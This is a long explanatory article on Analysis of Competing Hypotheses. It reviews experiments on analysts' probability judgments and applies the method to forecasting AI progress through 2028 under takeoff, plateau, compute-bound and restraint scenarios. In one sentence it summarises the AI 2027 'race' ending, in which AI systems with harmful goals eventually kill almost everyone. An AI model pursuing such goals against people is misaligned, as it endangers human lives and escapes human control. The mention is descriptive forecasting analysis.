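One reason is that the analysts' probabilities were much too high overall. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have summed to 1. On average they summed to 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it, though chance could explain the difference between the groups (p = 0.13). Psychologists call this excess an unpacking effect. People tend to give the separate parts of a possibility more total probability than the whole. When the researchers asked only whether the man belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers summed to about 1 in both groups.

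Excess probability accounted for 73 percent of the error in the ACH group and 50 percent in the other group, a statistically significant difference. After the researchers adjusted everyone's answers to sum to 1, the two groups' errors differed by only 0.01. The ACH group was also no better at ranking the hypotheses. Its rankings had an average correlation with the correct order of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for the other group, where 1 would be a perfect match. This weakens the defense that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses and that its users merely expressed their rankings in inflated numbers.

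ACH did help analysts recognise useful clues. The researchers asked them to rate the usefulness of all 12 clues and compared the ratings with how much each clue improves the chance of naming the right tribe. With no clues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45 percent of the time. Someone who learns whether the man is under 40 should guess Dengo if he is and Bango if he isn't, and will be right 58.5 percent of the time. Learning whether he uses social media doesn't help, because no other tribe becomes more likely than Dengo either way. The correlation between the ratings and these gains was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it, a very large and statistically significant difference.

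This skill didn't make the ACH users more accurate. Among the other analysts, those who rated the clues better tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but among ACH users there was almost no relation (−0.10). Mandel and his co-authors hadn't expected this difference and wanted to see whether it would recur. That is sensible, because with 25 people in each group, two correlations can easily differ this much by chance. They suggested that working across the rows helps analysts judge the evidence, but that adding up minuses is a poor way to combine it.

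A simpler explanation is that this problem was unusually hard for a method that leaves out priors, in this case the tribes' population shares. Multiplying all the likelihoods perfectly but starting from equal priors gives an error of 0.14, slightly worse than giving every tribe 25 percent. ACH would have looked better if the four tribes had been equal in size.

### What the analysts did with the steps

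Dhami and colleagues studied the written work of the same fifty analysts. Their paper describes how the analysts reached their answers and doesn't report a second experiment.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
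| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are below 25 because the researchers couldn't judge everyone's written work on every point.)

The ACH users were more thorough, but they were barely more likely to choose the right tribe. They also used the population shares much less. ACH allows analysts to use the shares, and Heuer's broad definition of evidence could include the size of a tribe. But an analyst filling in a matrix of clues may overlook a fact that applies to a whole column. Using the shares did not guarantee success either. About half of the untrained analysts used them, but only a third of the untrained analysts chose the Conda.

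Nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. Heuer wanted analysts who disagreed with their matrix to find the missing factor and add it, but these nine evidently hadn't. Only one ACH user applied the marks consistently from clue to clue, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Across both groups, four of the five consistent scorers chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 inconsistent ones. Five people are too few to establish much, but a matrix with inconsistent marks is hard to defend in any case.

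When ranking the tribes, 19 of the 25 ACH users added up both pluses and minuses instead of only the minuses. This weakens the theory that adding up only the minuses kept good judgments about clues from leading to good probabilities.

Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix on their own initiative, and 14 of those 16 put the hypotheses in columns, as ACH does. The experiment may therefore understate any benefit of the table itself.

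### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Two simple calculations reduced the error by far more than the groups differed from one another. The first was to adjust each analyst's probabilities to the closest set that sums to 1. For example, if an analyst gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2, and subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total is easier and reduced the error slightly more, to 0.13.

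Much of this gain came from removing an obvious mistake, and the adjusted numbers still gave little information about which tribe was likely. The psychologist Jon Baron checked this for Mandel and colleagues by shuffling each analyst's four numbers among the tribes. The shuffled answers had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the real ones. An analyst who gave every tribe 25 percent would also have had an error of 0.13.

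In the second calculation, the researchers averaged the adjusted answers of different analysts. The average of all fifty had an error of 0.09, 61 percent below the original 0.23. Most of the improvement came from the first few analysts. Adding a second and a third each brought a significant gain, but no later addition did. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities summed closer to 1, but this did slightly worse than a plain average.

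However, averaging reduced the error of random answers by about as much. Random sets of four probabilities average out to 25 percent each, which is not far from the correct answer in this problem. Averaging also could not have made the results worse, because on this measure the error of an averaged answer can never exceed the average error of the individual answers.

The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts had some knowledge, which their individual mistakes had hidden. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the order came closer to the correct one, whereas averaging random answers didn't improve it. Even so, after two rounds of arithmetic, the estimates from fifty trained analysts had about the same error as using the population shares as the estimates.

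### When the evidence is unreliable

Supporters of ACH could object that real analysts rarely get exact percentages, and that the method is for vague and doubtful information. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on such information. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to imagine working for a law-enforcement agency. In each of six cases, participants judged whether someone suspected of painting graffiti was a gang member or a street artist. About half used a version of ACH modelled on a common software tool, which gives less weight to evidence the user rates as unreliable or irrelevant.

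The evidence in each case was a background check that described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and a claim from each of two informants. The informants were rated on NATO's system, which uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. A1 means that the source is completely reliable and the claim is completely credible. F3 means that the source's reliability can't be judged and the claim is possibly true.

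These cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether each person's judgments were coherent, meaning consistent with one another. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each phrase and rating. On average, they took "highly likely" to mean 77 percent and "likely" 68 percent, and they thought an A1 claim had an 83 percent chance of being accurate and an F3 claim 44 percent. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to work out what each person should conclude from their own figures.

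Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 percent and expects an F3 informant to be right 55 percent of the time and an A1 informant 95 percent. According to the background check, the suspect is likely a street artist, and an F3 informant agrees. The probability that he is a street artist rises only from 75 to 79 percent, since an F3 informant is barely more accurate than a coin flip. Then an A1 informant says that he is a gang member, and the probability that he is a street artist falls to 16 percent.

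ACH didn't bring people closer to their own Bayesian answers. Overall, participants favoured the same hypothesis as Bayes' rule about 65 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. They were also far too cautious. The probabilities from Bayes' rule were on average 33 percentage points away from 50 percent, but the participants' probabilities, adjusted to sum to 1, were only 13 points away. The unadjusted probabilities summed to more than 1 in both groups, and ACH didn't significantly change this.

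The six cases formed three pairs, identical within each pair except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped. A perfectly consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users were off from this by 22 points on average and the comparison group by 18, a small difference on the border of statistical significance. At the least, the result does not support the common belief that a written procedure makes judgments more consistent.

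Participants also chose one answer in each case, and only 74 percent of their choices agreed with the probabilities they had just given. ACH had no significant effect on this agreement. Karvetski and Mandel contrast this result with an earlier experiment in which Mandel trained intelligence analysts in Bayesian reasoning. Before a brief training session, 53 percent of the analysts chose the more probable answer in all eight problems, and afterward 83 percent did. That is a larger improvement in coherence than any experiment described here found for ACH, though the task was different.

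Many ACH users gave weight to claims they thought were as likely to be false as true, which shouldn't affect the ranking of hypotheses. Such claims had about 30 percent of the influence of claims the users considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three worthless informants might cancel out one excellent one. They didn't collect the same ratings from the comparison group, so ACH may not be the cause. Still, the mistake would be easy to make when forecasting AI, because three anonymous posts about a secret breakthrough might fill three rows of a matrix while a careful measurement fills only one.

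Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. Karvetski and Mandel report that in another experiment, which they ran with Irwin, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. In the same experiment, mock analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the comparison group's, but the average of their judgments was less accurate after they used ACH than before.

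### A real election and real intelligence reports

A few studies have used questions about the real world. A blog post, *Reduce Bias In Analysis* (2014), describes an experiment in which 115 intelligence students spent about an hour researching the coming presidential election in Honduras and then forecast the winner. The experimenter divided them into four groups:

- 28 students worked without ACH, and 79 percent forecast correctly.
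- 27 used ACH after a 20-minute lesson on weighing evidence and judging sources, and 65 percent were right.
- 30 used ACH without being able to mark evidence as highly consistent or highly inconsistent, and 53 percent were right.
- 30 used ACH with those stronger marks but without the lesson, and 45 percent were right.

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. The last group was the least accurate, even though it showed the least confirmation bias in a separate test after the forecast. The post concludes that analysts should care about accuracy rather than bias. That is reasonable advice, but one election is weak evidence for it. Every student forecast the same event, so if a group simply followed the conventional wisdom, its apparent skill would have depended on whether the favourite won. The figures are also incomplete. For instance, 45 percent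 of 30 students is 13.5 students, so some answers are probably missing.

The same post compares the result with Drew Brasfield's 2009 thesis at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania. In his experiment, participants who used ACH were significantly less biased than those who didn't, and slightly but not significantly more accurate. ACH users thus forecast slightly better in his experiment and slightly worse in the other, and in neither did less bias bring a clear gain in accuracy.

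Evidence from working intelligence agencies is even harder to interpret. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) draws on interviews with managers and specialists in analytic methods, a discussion with analysts, and a small sample of finished reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority of reports that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others, though they didn't always make the reasoning behind the technique clear.

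The review covered structured techniques in general, so ACH may have contributed little to the result. Analysts might also choose such techniques when a question already has many possible answers. Some offices reportedly used them most on hard issues for senior readers. A report can discuss many outcomes and still misjudge which is likely. The agencies' quality reviews didn't assess whether the analysis was accurate, so they couldn't show whether the techniques improved these judgments.

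Agencies can measure the accuracy of numerical forecasts about events that will soon happen or fail to happen. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market, in which US analysts gave forecasts and could see the combined estimate of the others. The study found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those reached by conventional analysis. But Mandel argued in a 2019 commentary that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate than intelligence reports.

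### Forecasts without a census

Mandel and his co-authors expected critics to say that the tribe problem was too neat. They replied that real problems are murkier, and that they saw no reason why ACH should help with hard problems when it had failed with an easy one. This is a fair challenge to supporters, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps with real problems. Like most of the bias experiments, the tribe problem supplied the hypotheses and the evidence. It also supplied exact percentages, which ACH users had to turn into rougher marks, and they would lose less precision this way if the evidence were vague. The graffiti experiment removed the exact percentages and still found no benefit, but it also supplied the hypotheses, and each case had only three items of evidence.

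A bigger difference is that AI futures have no agreed base rates. In the tribe problem, everyone could see that the Acanda were rare, so ignoring this was plainly an error. A forecaster who leaves out priors because there are no agreed base rates is still in effect giving the hypotheses equal priors, and these depend on how the forecaster has divided up the possibilities. With four AI futures, plateau and restraint start with a combined 50 percent. If the forecaster merges those two into a single "slowdown", it starts with 33 percent, although nothing about AI has changed.

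Priors matter most when the evidence supports two hypotheses almost equally. In the tribe problem, the clues favoured the Acanda over the Conda by so little that anyone who thought the Conda were 10 percent more common would have judged the Conda more likely. A forecaster can look for such near-ties in a matrix about AI without knowing the true base rates, and a near-tie means that the evidence doesn't show which of the two futures is more likely.

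A forecaster can assign too much total probability with or without base rates. Someone who considers the four AI futures one at a time will probably find a convincing story for each, and could easily give them probabilities that total 150 percent. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson answered that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline what might happen, not to predict it. That doesn't help someone who wants probabilities for AI futures, but they can easily guard against the excess by making the four figures sum to 100 percent.

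Averaging several forecasters is also easy, but it might help less than it did with the tribes. Averaging cancels mistakes only when people make different ones, and people forecasting AI read many of the same company announcements and test results. The correct probabilities in the tribe problem were also fairly even, so moving estimates towards 25 percent for each tribe added little error. If the evidence justified 90 percent for one AI future, a group of confused forecasters whose estimates averaged 25 percent for each future would still be 65 points too low on that one.

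## Step 1: defining the AI scenarios so that they can be told apart

Three commonly discussed AI futures, takeoff, plateau and compute-bound progress, can overlap because the first two describe how fast AI progresses and the third describes why it progresses at that speed. If a chip shortage cuts progress to a third of its recent speed, someone who follows test scores will correctly call the result a plateau, and someone who follows chip factories will correctly call it compute-bound.

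Because of this overlap, news of a chip shortage would get a plus in the matrix under both plateau and compute-bound progress. It would then seem to have no diagnostic value, even though it should help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of ideas. The probabilities would also be meaningless, because some futures would count twice. Every possible future therefore has to fit exactly one scenario.

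### Sorting questions

One way to do this is to replace the labels with questions that someone can answer in a fixed order after the forecast period ends. In this example, the period runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028.

The questions need a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Forecasters can use a capability index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score, as long as they choose it in advance and don't switch later. The recent speed is the index's average yearly gain over the two years to the end of September 2026. If this was 15 points, the speed has doubled when the index gains 30 points in 12 months, and has fallen below half when it gains fewer than 7.5. Forecasters can measure the growth of computing power (compute) by counting how many times a year the leading developers' supply doubles.

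| | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In any 12 months, was progress at least twice as fast as before, with AI systems doing much of the research and compute growth explaining less than half of the speedup? | Takeoff | Go to 2 |
| 2 | In any 12 months, was progress less than half as fast as before? | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3 | Did laws, agreements or developers' decisions to hold AI back cause at least half of the fall? | Restraint | Go to 4 |
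| 4 | Did a shortage of compute cause at least half of the fall? | Compute-bound progress | Plateau |
| 5 | Over the whole period, did the speed of progress follow the growth of compute? | Compute-bound progress | Outside the four |

Question 1 needs a rule for how much of a speedup in progress compute explains. The simplest is to assume that progress speeds up in proportion to compute growth, so if compute grows 1.3 times as fast as before, progress should also be 1.3 times as fast. If progress is instead 2.4 times as fast, compute explains 0.3 of the increase of 1.4, or 21 percent, and the future can count as a takeoff. If compute had grown 1.9 times as fast, it would explain 64 percent, and the answer to question 1 would be no. The same arithmetic works for the fall in speed in question 4. For question 5, speed follows compute if the two ratios are within 0.25 of each other.

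The proportional rule is a convention and could easily be wrong. For example, new chips may take months to affect results. But two forecasters who accept the rule will assign the same future to the same scenario, even if they disagree about what drives AI progress.

Restraint (question 3) comes before compute (question 4) in the table because a treaty might work by capping compute, and the reverse order would count a successful treaty as a compute shortage. Question 3 covers only decisions to hold AI back, so if a developer stops training larger systems because they no longer repay the cost, that counts as a plateau. If restraint and a compute shortage each cause a third of the fall, neither reaches half, but calling the result a "plateau" would be misleading, so it belongs outside the four scenarios.

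Steady progress with steady compute growth counts as compute-bound under question 5. This is a generous reading, because progress and compute can grow together without one causing the other. Anyone who expects the next two years to look much like the last two should put most of their probability in this column.

The index also has to keep working until the end of 2028. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk magazine, 2025), two groups of writers who disagree sharply about AI's long-term future agreed that AI systems will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Once systems answer nearly every question correctly, scores can hardly rise, so an index built from those benchmarks will flatten even if AI is improving faster than ever. Forecasters therefore need an index whose maintainers can add harder tests on the same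 scale, and a substitute named in advance in case the maintainers stop updating it.

### Two invented futures

Suppose power shortages delay new data centres throughout 2027. Compute, which had been doubling twice a year, doubles only 0.8 times, and the index gains 6 points instead of 15. Both are growing at 0.4 of their earlier rates. No 12-month period shows a takeoff, so the answer to question 1 is no. Progress has fallen below half its earlier rate, and nobody has limited training. Compute growth has fallen by as much as progress has, so the shortage explains the whole slowdown and the future is compute-bound, though newspapers might well call it a plateau.

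The other future is harder to classify. In early 2028 two leading developers stop their largest training runs, citing safety, and cancel chip orders. The index gains 5 points that year, and compute doubles once instead of twice. But the developers' latest systems were also disappointing, and a former executive claims that safety was an excuse for cutting an investment that no longer paid off.

Progress is at a third of its earlier speed, so the sorting reaches question 3. This future is restraint if the developers meant what they said, or a plateau if the executive is right. It isn't compute-bound in either case, even though compute growth halved, because the developers chose not to buy chips that were available. More precise wording wouldn't settle whether it is restraint or a plateau, since the answer depends on motives that outsiders may never learn. Forecasters can at least decide in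 advance who will judge. For instance, three people might answer separately, and the future would count as outside the four scenarios if no two of them agreed.

### The last 10 percent

Some futures won't fit any of the columns. Human researchers might find a much better way to train AI systems and double the speed of progress without AI doing much of the research. Better algorithms might keep progress steady while compute growth collapses. Judges might disagree about whether there was a slowdown. In the example, these futures together get an illustrative probability of 10 percent, and the four named futures share the other 90.

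It's tempting to add a fifth column called "other" and mark it like the rest. But a mark records how well an item fits a hypothesis, and "other" is a collection of hypotheses that fit the same item very differently. Its likelihood would be an average:

P(E | other) = the sum of P(E | Oᵢ) × P(Oᵢ | other) over all the unnamed futures

Here Oᵢ is one of the unnamed futures. Suppose there are only two, a human discovery and a disputed slowdown, and the evidence is a sudden jump in test scores in 2027. If the jump has a likelihood of 0.8 under the discovery and 0.2 under the slowdown (both numbers are invented), its average likelihood under "other" is 0.74 when the discovery is nine times as probable as the slowdown, and 0.26 when the slowdown is nine times as probable as the discovery. The same evidence could thus be fairly likely or fairly unlikely under "other". To choose a mark, the analyst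 would have to name the futures and judge how probable each is, and could then give each one its own column.

So the 10 percent for unnamed futures stays outside the matrix, and the evidence only redistributes the other 90 percent among the four named ones. If the evidence raises takeoff's share of that 90 percent to 40 percent, for example, takeoff's probability is 0.40 × 0.90, or 36 percent. Keeping the 10 percent fixed assumes that the evidence is as likely under the unnamed futures, taken together, as under the four named ones. An item that is improbable under all four, with a minus in every column, may be a sign that the matrix is missing a scenario, and several such items make the assumption doubtful.

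### Where published scenarios draw the line

Several groups have published AI scenarios, but none of the sets below would work unchanged as the columns of this matrix. The groups mostly wanted to help people prepare or to start an argument, and they chose the boundaries between scenarios to suit those aims.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people. The group thought claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, so they made theirs as concrete and quantitative as they could. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, developers continue despite signs that their AI systems have harmful goals, and the systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading company pauses briefly and switches to a safer design.

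Both endings of *AI 2027* belong in the takeoff column. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of its writers, told interviewer Daniel Filan that even the slowdown ending has an uncomfortably fast explosion of capability. The endings differ in whether people keep control. Lifland said the team wrote two because they wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

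AI as Normal Technology, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because firms and institutions take time to adopt it. It is therefore not a plateau scenario, though people often treat it as the opposite of AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new AI system disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. Their view is compatible with compute-bound progress, a plateau or restraint. A matrix with "AI 2027" and "normal technology" as its two columns would mostly compare a claim about what AI systems will be able to do with a claim about how quickly people will use them.

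Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write dated scenarios. They think such forecasting makes sense only within their opponents' worldview, and that human choices could still lead to radically different futures. This is a reasonable objection to a detailed story about 2045, but it has less force against a question about one index over 27 months, and they themselves want better measurements of what AI is doing now.

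The International AI Safety Report 2026 has four scenarios for 2030 in which, according to the law firm Trowers, AI progress stalls, slows, continues rapidly, or accelerates towards human-level capability. The scenarios come from *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which the OECD published to give policymakers a baseline for thinking about how AI might advance or slow down. They suit a government that needs to know how capable AI may become. But they are defined by level of capability, so a slowdown caused by scarce chips and one caused by a treaty could end up in the same scenario.

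The scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also mix the speed of AI progress with its cause. The five core scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In The Plateau, the compute used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 in Take off, and its growth then slows more sharply. An observer who saw progress and compute growth slow together could not tell from this alone which had caused the other.

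CFG explains that it expects investors to spend less in a plateau. In one of its endings, a large training run in 2027 brings returns too small to justify another. Compute growth slows because progress has been disappointing, so this ending would count as a plateau under the sorting questions, as long as there was no shortage.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian researchers Cass-Beggs and da Mota, has a similar difficulty. It allows a plateau to come from either natural bottlenecks or policy decisions, which merges two of the four columns here. It also treats plateau and fast progress as somewhat interchangeable, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it, unless governments had imposed the plateau. That is sensible for a security service, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by asking only whether progress stayed slow for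 12 months, whatever happens afterwards.

The bigger obstacle to borrowing a published set of scenarios is that its writers may have left out likely futures. CFG omitted futures in which anyone can download powerful AI systems but no large-scale misuse follows, because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concentrated on extreme scenarios because people tend to neglect them. CFG also considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each one seriously. These are good choices for planning, but leaving a likely future out of a matrix inflates the probabilities of the futures that remain.

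### How many columns, how much detail and how long

Each extra distinction multiplies the number of possible columns. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, giving 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, partly to avoid overwhelming readers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cut 30 combinations to five.

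Another reason to keep an ACH matrix small is that the analyst has to mark every item of evidence under every hypothesis. With 20 items, four hypotheses need 80 judgments and ten need 200. Using only four loses some useful distinctions. For instance, restraint includes both a treaty and a voluntary pause, which might have quite different consequences. Splitting it into two hypotheses would be worthwhile if some of the evidence were more likely under one than under the other, but otherwise would only add work.

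Detail also makes a scenario less likely to be true. Lifland acknowledged this to Filan, but said that specific claims give people something to examine and dispute. If a story has four details, each with a 70 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is only 24 percent. *AI 2027* had to give its AI systems particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

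Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in 27 months is about 56 percent. Columns should therefore be broad enough to include many different stories. Detailed stories still help the analyst list what to expect under each hypothesis. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and a forecaster can ask the same question to find signs that would precede a takeoff.

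The deadline affects the probabilities as much as the definitions do. To count as a takeoff, the index must gain at least 30 points in a 12-month period ending by 31 December 2028. If progress kept its earlier speed until October 2028, the index would have gained only about 11 points that year by then, and progress would have to speed up at least fivefold to meet the threshold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts from the *AI 2027* side that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, or between 2027 and 2035. The end of 2028 covers only the early part of that range, so the lack of a takeoff by then would be some evidence against this view but wouldn't refute it.

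The two sides may also disagree least about the near term. Some of the Asterisk article's writers spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. They called for measurements that could show earlier which future is coming. A 2035 deadline would capture more of the dispute, but forecasters would wait much longer to learn who was right, and today's evidence would be less informative. The 2028 deadline is a compromise, and a forecaster who cares mainly about the 2030s should build a separate matrix for that decade.

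### Finding the hypotheses nobody has thought of

Heuer based his warning that people overlook possibilities on research by the psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma. Nobody seems to have measured how many possibilities people overlook when they forecast AI, which would be hard because there is no complete list to compare their forecasts with.

CFG's work is a small example of how the mixed group Heuer recommends can help. CFG sent its drafts to 20 outside experts in fields such as AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy and biotechnology. The first drafts assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. After feedback that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, CFG added this as a separate ending. One added ending doesn't show that mixed groups generally find more hypotheses, but CFG's own staff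 had evidently missed an important possibility.

Who belongs in the group is debatable. CFG excluded people who worked directly for AI companies, to protect its independence. The workshop that considered Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios had about 30 participants, including people from the AI industry, security officials and researchers. Company staff have a stake in the answer, but they may also be the first to know that a method has stopped working. Their bias does little harm when the group is listing hypotheses, since a bad suggestion only takes time to reject, but it would do more harm when the group marks the evidence.

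Language models can also suggest hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases drawn from research papers, company filings, accident investigations and engineers' accounts of computer failures. The researchers used AI systems to remove the conclusions from each case, then asked each model which hypotheses were worth investigating. Another language model compared the answers in pairs on qualities such as support in the facts, breadth and usefulness. Its overall ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts, though the match was weaker in biomedicine.

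Hypotheses from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ranked above those taken from the original documents. This is encouraging, but the judge rated how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they turned out to be true.

Zhong and colleagues also let each model choose from 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was close to zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12 to 21 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60 points, and its share fell from 72 to 57 percent.

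The average combines two kinds of case with different results. In the published ratings for finance, computer failures and accidents, where models could offer several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, and the average gain across all 15 was about 25 points. In the scientific cases, which asked for a single hypothesis, only three models did better. A list of AI futures is more like the first kind, so these results are mildly encouraging for using such techniques. They are weak evidence about ACH itself, because each model used its own mix of the 12 techniques.

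Some models produced several plausible hypotheses while working through the techniques, then left most of them out of their final answers. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. They noticed it in a selection of the models' working, so it's unclear how common it is. A forecaster can guard against it by asking a model to list as many futures as it can before asking which ones matter, and by keeping the full list.

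## Step 2: choosing and wording the evidence

Two forecasters who agree about AI may still mark a cell differently because they read the row differently, so much of step 2 is careful wording. For example, "AI is speeding up" can't go into the matrix as it stands, even though many people would accept it as fact. It could refer to the last two months or the last ten years, and to test scores, sales or research. It has no source that a colleague could check. It is also close to the definition of a takeoff, so anyone who accepts the row has partly accepted that hypothesis before marking any cells.

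To repair the row, a forecaster needs an actual measurement. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can serve as the index that step 1 calls for. The row then becomes: "In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024."

This changes the meaning as well as the wording. Epoch found that scores began to climb faster after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The original row would have hidden the fact that the record has followed a straight line since then, with no sign of a further speedup.

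### Rules for a usable row

Each row should contain one observation. If a row combines higher spending with higher scores, nobody can mark it under a future that fits only one of them. Each row also needs a date, because the running example uses only what was public by 30 September 2026. The same cut-off has to apply to all news, or a forecaster could keep the matrix open until news they liked came out.

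Evidence should come from the original source wherever possible. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The headline of a Decoder article about Anthropic's plans, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. The two figures may count different things, but someone who reads only the headline can't tell what either one counts.

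The forecaster should also record how the measurement was made and leave out words that interpret it. "Already 26 percent" and "only 26 percent" give the same number but could lead to opposite marks. When the source has a stake in the answer, the row should record that the source made the claim. We can be certain that Anthropic said its AI does more of the research than before, but less certain that this is true. The forecaster then estimates how likely Anthropic would be to say so under each future.

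### Assumptions and missing observations

Heuer wanted assumptions on the list too, and the evidence about AI research depends on a large one about how much faster AI improves when it makes a company's researchers more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if researchers simply worked about five times as fast, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight times. If AI really has made researchers four times as productive, progress has nearly doubled by Redwood's estimate but is far from doubling by Anthropic's.

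Nobody has observed the right conversion. A company could learn more about it by having some teams work without AI for several months, but that would be expensive. In the example, the assumed conversion is in a note beside row 2, because it affects the analysis mainly through that row. The note should include all three estimates, so that a reader can see whose assumption the row relies on.

When evidence is missing, Heuer asks whether anyone would have seen it if it existed. The public scores show neither a flattening nor a second speedup, and the answer to his question differs between the two. Developers release models every few weeks and Epoch scores many of them, so a year without gains would be hard to miss. The lack of flattening is therefore good evidence that a plateau had not begun by September 2026, though it doesn't rule out one that begins in 2027.

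A speedup inside a company is easier to miss because Epoch's index mostly covers released models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that Anthropic's acceleration becomes visible only when one includes the company's unreleased models.

### The five rows

The example uses these five rows:

1. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.
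2. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.
3. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", as rated by its own models, had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.
4. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year.
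5. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

The index in row 1 combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores of 13 reasoning models, each of which held the record when it came out. The last of these, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026, so the line is an extrapolation after that date.

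The extrapolation has held up so far. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch's September page on the model lists its score as 167. Comparing that score directly with the record at the end of September 2024 (136.6), without using the line, gives a gain of about 15 points a year. Step 1 defined the recent speed this way, so its thresholds of 30 points for a takeoff and 7.5 for a slowdown can stand.

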